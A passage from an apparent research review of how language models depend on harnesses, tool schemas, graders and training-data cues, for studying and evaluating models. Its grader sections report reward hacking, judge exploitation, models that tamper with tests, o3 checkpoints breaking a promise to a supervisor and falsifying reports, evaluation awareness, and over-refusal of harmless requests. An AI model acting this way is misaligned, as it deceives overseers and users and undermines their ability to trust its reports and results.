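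Someone with a single fine-tuned model can look for an interaction by testing it and its original version in two settings. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) did this for SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models fine-tuned to work in the SWE-agent harness. The models attempted coding tasks in that harness, with a limit of ten steps, and without any harness.

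| Model | Score in SWE-agent | Score without a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (original) | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (original) | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 39.6 | 66.6 |

Fine-tuning made the smaller model much better inside the harness and much worse outside it. A difference in harness quality could not produce both changes. The larger model improved inside the harness without getting worse outside it, so training in one harness does not always damage performance elsewhere.

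The step limit also had a large effect. With 75 steps instead of ten, the larger SWE-agent-LM scored 63.5 in the harness, nearly as much as without the harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, warns that benchmark scores combine the effects of the harness's design, the model's ability, the prompts, and incidental settings such as step limits and cost caps. It suggests changing one component at a time, such as comparing two control loops with the same tools and model.

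The Qwen team reports a closely related comparison using Terminus 2, a harness for command-line tasks that accepts actions in either XML or JSON. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-4.7 scored 44.9% with XML and 37.1% with JSON, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 38.8% with XML and 49.4% with JSON. If one format were better for all models, both should have scored higher with it. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, though, so the differences are imprecise.

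### Stable scores in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Some recent models' scores vary much less between harnesses. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives results for the model in eight configurations, with the same weights, tasks and sampling settings. DeepSWE v1.1 consists of software engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 of command-line tasks. The last column shows which configurations the report names when describing RL training.

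| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Named in RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% | No |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% | Yes |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% | No |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% | Yes |

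The scores span 8.7 points on one benchmark and 6.5 on the other, and none collapsed as they did in Orchard. DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities are not closely tied to one harness, which it considers consistent with the model's varied training data. Of the two configurations that the report does not name in RL training, one came first on DeepSWE and the other second to last, so using an unfamiliar harness did not clearly lower scores. But mini-SWE closely resembles the Minimal mode, since both give the agent a single command-line tool, and the report may not list every training harness.

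The table cannot show that varied training made the model stable, because it has no control. A suitable control would be a copy of the same model, given the same amount of RL in one harness and tested in all eight configurations. If the copy failed in the other harnesses, varied training would explain the stability. If it also scored between 65% and 75% everywhere, the stability would have come from something else, such as the model's size or its earlier training. The cause of the remaining differences is also unclear from the table. OpenCode may be a weaker harness for every model, or DeepSeek's model may be less suited to it.

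DeepSeek also tested the model in four versions of Claude Code. It scored between 68.4% and 69.8% on DeepSWE, so routine updates made little difference. But the model's RL training had included several versions of Claude Code, and a model trained on only one might be more sensitive to updates.

### Changing one part of the interface

Comparisons of whole harnesses change the system prompt, tools and control flow together, but Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed individual parts in a simulated environment with map searches and calculations. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with RL until both did well in the unchanged environment, then applied changes that neither had seen.

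Neither copy depended much on exact syntax. Both still worked when the researchers renamed the field for a tool's parameters from "arguments" to "args", or returned results as a Markdown table or plain text instead of JSON. The cross-harness tests did produce malformed calls, perhaps because they involved much larger changes.

Tool names had a stronger effect, especially after SFT. In one test, the researchers replaced every name with a random identifier such as "Tool_2A3D", so the model had to choose tools by their descriptions. The SFT copy called the wrong tools much more often, while the RL copy kept more of its accuracy. In another test, the SFT copy often called a tool that had kept its familiar name, even though the tool's description now prohibited its use.

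The copies also reacted differently to unexpected results. When a tool returned a message saying it was obsolete and naming a replacement, the RL copy switched to the new tool. The SFT copy tended to continue as if the call had succeeded, and sometimes invented the result. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the SFT examples, in which every call worked, so the model never had to change its plan in response to a result. During RL, the model encountered failed calls. One of their experiments supports this explanation: the redirection test lowered the SFT copy's accuracy by 45.3 points, but by only 3.2 points after the researchers added examples of unexpected feedback to its training data. The difference between the copies may therefore have more to do with what each encountered in training than with SFT and RL as methods.

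Some dependences remained after RL. The RL copy was still sensitive to vague or wordy requests, and both copies did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to be used. Both often followed the old order even though the documentation stated the new one. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, both usually gave an answer instead of saying that the task was impossible, though the RL copy typically acknowledged the error first.

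Some of these weaknesses existed before SFT. The prohibited-tool test lowered accuracy by 29.8 points in the original model and by 50.4 after 800 steps of SFT. The drop grew from 8.5 to 45.3 points on the redirection test and from 8.5 to 28.0 on the reversed-order test. Part of the increase may be because the trained model had more accuracy to lose. Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training continues, but in these three tests the SFT model's drops were largest at 200 steps and somewhat smaller at 800.

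These three tests show whether a model follows the current documentation or repeats what it learned in training. They are not pure swap tests, because they also change what the agent should do. Renaming a tool without changing its function comes closer to isolating an incidental feature.

### What to rerun before changing a tool schema or system prompt

An operator usually cannot train a new model for each harness, but can run the old and new configurations on the same tasks. The tasks should depend on the planned change.

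| Planned change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Tool names, parameters or call format | Ordinary tasks, with invalid calls counted separately from failed tasks |
| What a tool does, or the order in which tools must be used | Tasks that the agent can solve only by following the new documentation |
| Format of results or error messages | Tasks in which tools return errors, empty results or instructions to use another tool, including some impossible tasks |
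| Truncation or summaries of the history | Tasks long enough for the harness to shorten the history at least once |
| Planning instructions, stopping rules or step limits | Complete tasks from the first step to submission, under the old and new limits |
| Wording of the system prompt | A sample of all these tasks, plus safety tests |

The operator should rerun the old configuration rather than rely on an old score, and should keep the model version, sampling settings and step limit fixed unless one of them is the planned change. The swap-test calculations in an earlier section give the number of tasks needed. If the score falls, running a second model in both configurations helps to show whether the first model depended on the old configuration or the new harness is worse.

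Renaming a tool whose function has not changed adds an unnecessary risk. If the function does change, a new name is probably safer, because a model may act on what it learned about the old name and ignore the new description.

Safety tests belong in the same rerun, even if the new configuration completes as many tasks. The harness comparisons above measured task success, not whether the agent still refused harmful requests or respected limits on its access. Refusals in chat models can depend on the template and system prompt, so whether an agent follows its restrictions may depend on its harness too. An operator can check this by giving the agent harmful requests, tasks that it could finish faster by leaving its permitted folder, and tool results that contain instructions from an outsider. The agent should have the new tools during these tests, because refusing a request in chat does not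 show that it will also refuse when it can act.

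## Dependence on what the grader rewards

Unlike a chat template or a tool, which an operator can replace, the grader has usually gone by the time anyone uses the model, but it can still influence behaviour. The model may have learned fixed habits that the grader happened to favour, such as giving long answers. It may also have learned to represent the grader, work out what it rewards and act accordingly. Only the

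second kind of behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about grading, so an evaluator needs a different test for each.

### The judge-swap test

A developer can use a judge-swap test to find habits that a model learned from a particular judge. The developer scores the model before and after RL with the training judge, with a second judge not used in training, and against ground truth where it exists. If only the training judge's score rises, the model has learned to satisfy that judge. If both judges' scores rise but the number of correct answers does not, the judges share a weakness.

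In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a language-model judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 200 new problems, before RL and after 150 steps.

| Training judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
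|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

With the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance rose by 34 points while accuracy fell by 8. A developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge that Wang tested.

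Wang repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers, to check whether the judges had caused the poor results. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The 0.5B model's rose by only 2.2, which is within the margin of error, so the judges do not explain why that model failed to improve. They probably do explain its large losses, which did not occur when correct answers were rewarded.

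Accuracy during training was also misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, but in the cases Wang checked, most of the rise came from the model's random samples converging on the answers it was already most likely to give.

Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start were generally exploited less, and size alone did not predict exploitation well. Wang's scale runs from 0, where the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start, to 1, where it accepts all of them. The three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

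The same kind of test can show that an improvement is real. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following tasks, with the larger Qwen3-235B judging its answers against lists of criteria. The trained model gained about 6 and 9 points on two benchmarks of moral and legal reasoning scored by Claude Sonnet 4. It gained about 4 points on a third benchmark, where a program checks for exact answers and no judge is needed. This smaller gain is the most convincing because Claude Sonnet 4 was not a fully independent judge. An earlier Claude model was one of four whose answers supplied material for the criteria. Each figure comes from a single run.

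A more accurate judge does not always produce a better trained model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions using one of two judges, then scored the models with a stronger model that was not used in training. One judge, GPT-OSS-20B, was less accurate in all four settings when it gave marks from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts. But models trained on its 0-to-10 marks did better in seven of eight comparisons, although several of the differences were small. This is probably because the RL method uses differences between the marks for several answers to the same question, and the finer scale produced fewer ties.

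### What a model inherits from its judge

A judge-swap test can reveal a problem without showing which of the judge's errors will affect new questions. Yue and Vance investigated this in 814 RL runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). They taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. The graders included an answer key, several small judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers set by hand. Each run used 750 training questions and about as many new ones for testing.

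A grader's errors about individual answers hardly spread to new questions. One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a model could learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised wrong answers that were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36% of the model's wrong answers, which is no better than chance.

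Accurate grading carried over almost as poorly. As a baseline, Yue and Vance used models trained on a majority vote of their own earlier answers. Models trained by graders that knew the correct answers fixed only about one more answer per hundred new questions than the baseline models did.

A grader's errors about a whole category of question can spread to other questions in that category. The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A Qwen judge, set to be strict so that the model would learn to abstain, rejected eleven of these answers. At that setting it accepted only answers to which it gave more than a 98% chance of being right, and it gave "Rome" 96% as the capital of the Roman Republic. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including those of the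 Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still named nearly all present-day capitals.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by copying another judge's rejections into a fixed list and changing only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the other former-state capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. In a list with fewer rejections, changing the same twelve verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

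The model still knew the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of those it had refused. The grader had changed the conditions under which the model used its knowledge, much as a chat template can determine whether a model uses its ability to recognise a harmful request.

Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. Models trained with strict judges declined to give answers they knew on 25.5 of every hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections of similar strictness. A second judge might not reveal the problem either, because judges from different developers tended to reject the same correct answers. Even with a majority vote of five judges, one model lost 85% of the category and the other lost 95%. A judge-swap test therefore needs at least a sample of answers already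 known to be right or wrong, and separate results for each kind of question.

A grader's preferences about the form of an answer also carry over to new questions, since a model can apply them to any question. A grader that favoured long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Such a habit can be useful. One judge led Llama to answer the questions in a dataset in full sentences, and a third of its previously wrong answers became right.

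Yue and Vance recommend that developers collect answers the untrained model gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects in each category, then count refusals by category after training. For teaching abstention, they also suggest rewarding the answer that most of the model's own earlier samples agree on, without using a judge. On average, this worked about as well as using the answer key, and the two models lost only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they knew. Their one attempt to study a refusal task was inconclusive, so it is still unknown whether a safety judge's systematic errors spread in the same way.

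### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can learn to act on whatever it believes its grader rewards, which is more general than learning one judge's preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on such beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, includes an example in which a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's model o3 was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

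Ordinary tests rarely expose this tendency, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Varied training may help less here than it did in CoinRun, since a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards will keep scoring well.

A swap test can state different grader preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between the grader's preference and the users', treated it as a test, and wrote the code that users preferred. A well-aligned model could have given that answer, but so could a model that wants to please whoever is running the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning.

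### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Their method, contrastive synthetic-document fine-tuning, builds on earlier work in which researchers taught models false facts by training them on invented documents that treated those facts as true. The contrastive version has five steps.

1. Choose a behaviour with two mutually exclusive options, neither of which is better. The researchers used three features of Python code. One was whether a program builds a list with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop.
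2. Choose an authority to oppose the grader. The researchers used people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European Union law. They expected the law to matter least and included it as a control.
3. Generate articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the opposing authority prefers loops. Then generate a second set with the preferences reversed. Each set contains about 4,600 documents per authority.
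4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks and measure how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority prefers and never how AI models respond, because a model could simply imitate such descriptions. If R is the rate of comprehensions, the grader gap is

grader gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, authority prefers loops) − R(grader prefers loops, authority prefers comprehensions)

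If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the opposing authority just as strongly would produce rates of 30% and 80%, for a gap of −50. If the model tends to use comprehensions regardless of authority, both rates rise and the tendency largely cancels out. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or weighs them equally. Testing the grader against several authorities helps to distinguish these cases.

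A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers also report the gap in log-odds. For rates p₁ and p₂ in the two copies, this is

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

For 80% and 30%, the result is about 2.2. A gap of 15 percentage points is a difference of 1.56 in log-odds between rates of 95% and 80%, but only 0.60 between 57.5% and 42.5%.

The documents have to include an authority whose preference is the opposite of the grader's. If they mentioned only the grader, a model might start using comprehensions because it inferred that users wanted them too. Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem in early experiments, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and changed its code accordingly.

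### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test whether the gap identifies the right authority, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The copy trained to please the grader, for example, had a gap of 81 points against users. On three other evaluations, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model did, so its training may have only partly succeeded.

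Højmark and colleagues then tested two models from another organisation, Redwood Research. Both had learned through RL to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests that scored them. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more than Kimi K2.5.

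The documents never mentioned test tampering, so the wider gap suggests that learning to cheat made the models more responsive to graders in general. A later section covers other misconduct that can follow such training. The original gpt-oss-120b had a 33-point gap, which shows that a released model can favour the grader without being deliberately trained to cheat.

### The gap during o3's training

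Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities. None had received safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations.

The gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed close to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. The researchers examined several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise. One was that later checkpoints remembered the documents better, which could have magnified an existing preference for the grader while leaving gaps near zero unchanged. The increase was clear on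 two of the four main evaluations but smaller and less consistent on the other two.

They also replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its work. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

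| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the deception. This suggests that the checkpoint already behaved as if the grader rewarded completion. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second evaluation, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

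These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and all the results come from one training run. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The method needed considerable adjustment to work reliably, because models could often state a new fact when asked but did not use it when doing tasks. A small gap in a new model might therefore mean only that the documents had little effect.

### What models write about graders, and what they leave out

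An approach that takes much less work is to read the model's reasoning and count references to grading. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, did this for the same o3 training run. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario presented to the model. On alignment evaluations, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of its training included no alignment tasks. Other forms of metagaming also became more common, even in one environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

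Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may notice the grader and ignore what it rewards, or act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. When the late o3 checkpoint did write about oversight, its reasoning often did not explain what it did next. It also referred to oversight with unexpected words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", and researchers recognised these references only after extensive reading.

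In the report-falsification evaluation, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses in the late o3 checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

Researchers can also look in a model's activations for signs that it is representing a grader. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published with the model, says that a monitor found such signs in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports a test of whether these representations affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed them in training environments, the model earned less reward, but its behaviour changed mostly in superficial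 habits of style and presentation, and serious misconduct did not noticeably increase. The representations were also less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

Anthropic also found that making the training environments look more like real use changed some of the model's coding behaviour considerably, but reduced its awareness of the grader only modestly, if at all. Some of the difference in behaviour between training and deployment must therefore have come from features of the environments rather than from awareness of the grader.

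### Reflexes or pursuit of reward

In 2026, researchers and experienced users disagreed about why models produce stock phrases, exaggerated reports of success and solutions that pass a test without solving the problem in everyday work. One explanation is that these are reflexes, actions that were rewarded during training and continue even when they no longer serve any purpose. The other is that the model pursues reward flexibly and changes its methods as its beliefs about the grader change. Correcting the grader and retraining may remove a reflex, but it might only teach a reward-seeking model what the new grader checks.

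The main evidence for reflexes is that many of these habits resist correction. A user can tell a model that a certain style is annoying, and the model can explain why, yet keep writing that way. A model that flexibly pursued the user's approval should stop. Those who favour this explanation also point out that models known for cheating on benchmarks rarely seem to cheat in ordinary conversations about software. If such models pursued a grade in every context, they would waste much of their effort looking for nonexistent graders and be far less useful than they are. On this view, the models do pursue reward, but mainly in tasks that resemble graded exercises.

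Defenders of the pursuit explanation reply that other users regularly see cheating in ordinary programming, especially when an agent works alone for hours. They also cite the contrastive experiments, in which behaviour changed with beliefs about the grader, which would not happen if cheating were a reflex. Cheating may be rare in conversation because, when a grader uses many criteria that the model cannot easily guess, doing what the user asked may be the best way to score well.

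A model that keeps a habit after a user complains may not be acting on reflex. It may learn from the complaint what this user wants without changing its beliefs about what a grader rewards. If it is still trying to satisfy a grader from training, the complaint gives it no reason to stop.

*RL creates split personas* (2026) offers a third explanation, arguing that RL can give a model different personas in different contexts. Talk about the grader may then be partly an excuse. RL can reinforce only reasoning that the model already sometimes produces, and a well-behaved model almost never says it is about to do something wrong. It is more likely to suggest that the user, or the grader, secretly wants the shortcut, so training strengthens those justifications instead. This might explain some of the dishonest behaviour in the o3 experiments. It explains the gap in coding style poorly, because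 a model doesn't need to excuse stylistic choices such as writing a loop.

Information about grading can affect more than coding style. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* compared Qwen3.6-27B's activations when a prompt promised automated grading with its activations when a prompt promised a human evaluator. Adding the difference to the model's activations changed how often it cheated, told falsehoods and chose violent actions in safety evaluations. The researchers were unsure whether the model was pursuing what it expected an automated grader to reward or had switched to a persona it had learned in automatically graded tasks.

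To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the task's appearance and the model's beliefs about the grader independently. Researchers could pick an everyday failure, such as claiming that unfinished work is complete, and use contrastive documents to teach one copy of the model that graders reward this failure and another that they penalise it. Both copies would then do the same work twice, presented once as an informal request from a user and once as an automated exercise with a score.

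| Explanation | Effect of beliefs in scored exercises | Effect of beliefs in informal requests |
|---|---|---|
| A reflex that occurs everywhere | None | None |
| A reflex or persona that scored exercises trigger | None, but the failure is more common here | None |
| Pursuit of reward only where grading seems likely | Large | Little or none |
| Pursuit of reward in general | Large | Large |

Højmark and colleagues have covered part of this design, but they measured coding style and honesty in evaluations, not everyday failures in ordinary use. The full experiment would also need to check that the documents had worked, since copies that ignored them would look like models with reflexes. To check this, the researchers could include a grader preference about quotation marks in the same documents. If the copies followed that preference but falsely claimed success equally often whatever they had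 learned about graders, the false claims would probably be a reflex.

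## Searching for unknown cues and tracing them to training data

A swap test can check only features that someone already suspects. Few evaluators would think to test whether the word "elucidate" makes a model write code, or whether a correct sum makes it say no. To find such cues, researchers can start from an unwanted behaviour, search for prompts that produce it, and look for the training examples that taught it. Murray and colleagues built SURF to find the failures and TURF to trace them to the training data.

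### How SURF searches

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) requires only sending prompts to a model and reading the responses, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. The user writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is inappropriate. For example, the rubric for unjustified contradiction gives the highest scores to responses that deny a fact the model should certainly get right, and low scores to any prompt that no reasonable person would write.

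The search combines attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted the attributes from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. Each round of the search has five steps.

1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new candidates.
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all of a candidate's attributes.
3. The model under test responds.
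4. Another language model, acting as judge, scores the response from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. SURF adds the candidates to a replay buffer, which keeps only the highest-scoring ones found so far.

In the first round, every attribute is equally likely to be drawn. After that, an attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the buffered candidates that used it:

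w(a) = Σ s_j, over all candidates j in the buffer that used attribute a

The chance of drawing an attribute is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. Suppose that there are only four attributes and the buffer holds three candidates, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Attributes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes-or-no question, arithmetic | 90 |
| 2 | Yes-or-no question, history | 70 |
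| 3 | History, written in Russian | 40 |

The weights are 160 for yes-or-no questions, 110 for history, 90 for arithmetic and 40 for Russian. They add up to 400, so the chances become 40%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 10%, instead of 25% each. If the next round produces a yes-or-no question about arithmetic and history that scores 80, it replaces candidate 3 in the buffer. The chances are then about 43% for yes-or-no questions, 30% for arithmetic, 27% for history and zero for Russian.

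As the formula is written, an attribute whose weight falls to zero cannot return, so a run can use only the attributes it drew in the first round, at most 1,800. This helps explain why separate runs settle on different kinds of failure, and why Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel. They allowed about 20 rounds, but the scores usually levelled off after 5 to 15.

The weights guide the search, but an attribute gains weight whenever it appears in the same prompt as an effective one, so history might have had nothing to do with the failures in the example. Identifying the cue still requires a swap test on the prompts that the search returns.

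### What the search found in released models

Murray and colleagues searched six commercial models from late 2025 and Tülu 3 for five behaviours occurring in the wrong context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different weather into a program, perhaps because the word "if" recurred. The table gives the percentage of each search's 75 final results that violated the rubric.

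| Model | Refusal of a harmless request | Unjustified contradiction | Analysis that ignores the user's distress | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
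| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages don't measure how often users encounter the failures. Fifteen runs of 15 rounds produce 81,000 candidates, and SURF reports only the worst. A model that failed on one candidate in a thousand would produce 81 failures, enough to fill all 75 places and score 100%. A low figure is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed failures. The search may have suited Tülu 3 better than the other models, since the attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge for the contradiction rubric and also had the lowest score on that behaviour, but it may have overlooked mistakes that it makes itself.

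The rewording test described earlier shows that most of the failures were not due to chance. It covered the 45 highest-scoring prompts from each of nine searches, and only the mathematics failures recurred at a low rate.

The cue behind a failure may remain unknown even when the failure is reproducible. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7 in dozens of phrasings, 20 times each. The model said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". It said no 65% of the time when "two" replaced the first digit, and never when all three numbers were written as words. The researchers found no clear pattern. Anthropic has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot search it for an explanation.

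### How TURF traces a failure

Tülu 3's data are public, so Murray and colleagues could use them to develop TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). A language model first writes ten attributes for every prompt and ten for every response in the SFT dataset. An embedding model then turns each attribute into a vector, so that attributes with similar meanings lie close together. Finally, TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, where "informal tone" and "casual register", for example, end up in the same cluster.

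Given a prompt and a faulty response, TURF takes four steps.

1. It identifies the crux, the attributes of the response that make it a failure. One language model describes the response without seeing the rubric, and another picks the most relevant of these descriptions. A single judge that saw both tended to write something useless, such as that the response did not follow instructions.
2. It retrieves the 1,000 response attributes in the training data that are most similar to the crux.
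3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs.
4. It assigns each attribute of the failing prompt to its nearest cluster. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one case, a user asked a model to explain the sorting method mergesort in ten words or fewer, without code, and the model replied with a long answer full of code. Among the retrieved training examples, the cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits, compared with 312 for prompts that mention Python and 3 for prompts in Korean. TURF would therefore suggest that the mention of a programming concept triggered the code.

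The count is not adjusted for how common each cluster is in the dataset, so an attribute that describes half of all prompts would score highly for almost any behaviour. A user can guard against this by comparing the count with the count for 1,000 randomly chosen examples.

### The cues in Tülu 3's data

Tülu 3 writes code when a request uses formal words, and TURF linked this behavior to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits. One example is the word "elucidate", which comes mostly from one coding dataset. No individual example in that dataset is wrong, and a person reading it would probably not notice a problem. The problem appears only when the dataset is mixed with others that contain few prompts this formal.

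A tiny set of examples can also have a wide effect. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it, yet the trained model sometimes says that Ai2 also made other companies' models. TURF's count for this trigger was nearly as high as it could be, but it was still only 212, so someone who ignored all low counts would have missed the cause.

The first section described two cues that lowered Tülu 3's benchmark scores, LaTeX and the layout of its fact-extraction exercises. Qwen2-7B was a control only for the layout. The evidence linking the LaTeX cue to the training data is that Tülu 3 generates made-up output from an algebra package that one of its mathematics training sets uses often.

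Some causes are easy to find without TURF. Tülu 3 refuses many harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples in which the assistant refuses to give technical details of that phone. The examples were presumably meant to protect confidential information. The model also answers short factual questions with fiction about 8% of the time on the prompts tested. Here the training data are clearly faulty. One prompt asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the response is a story about a boy named Alex.

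### Changing the data to confirm the cause

TURF finds correlations, so Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data to test whether the correlations were causal. They studied the roughly 250 questions about false inventions that had led Tülu 3 to deny that some real inventions existed. These questions are part of a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users.

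The researchers varied the number of false-invention questions and also added different numbers of questions about real inventions, with answers that accept the premise. Removing false-invention questions or adding real-invention ones made the model less likely to reject true facts. In every version it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones, so it kept the skill that the examples were meant to teach.

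Removing the rest of the larger dataset made the model contradict true statements less often in general, so the 250 questions were not the only source of the error. A developer who inspected only the examples with the matching format would have found the main cause of the error but missed the general tendency that added to it.

Adding balancing examples corresponds to filling in the missing rows of the toy model in the first section. Once the same question format appears with both true and false premises, it no longer predicts a denial, and the model has to use what it has learned about the invention. Balancing also preserves what the original examples taught, which deletion may not. But the developer must know the cue before writing the balancing examples.

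These experiments repeated only the SFT stage, so they do not show how RL would affect the repairs. In the original Tülu 3, later training did not reliably remove the cues. Even after RL on mathematics problems with checkable answers, the model still tended to use the algebra package when a question contained LaTeX, although the invented output often made its answers wrong.

### A safeguard that preference training weakened

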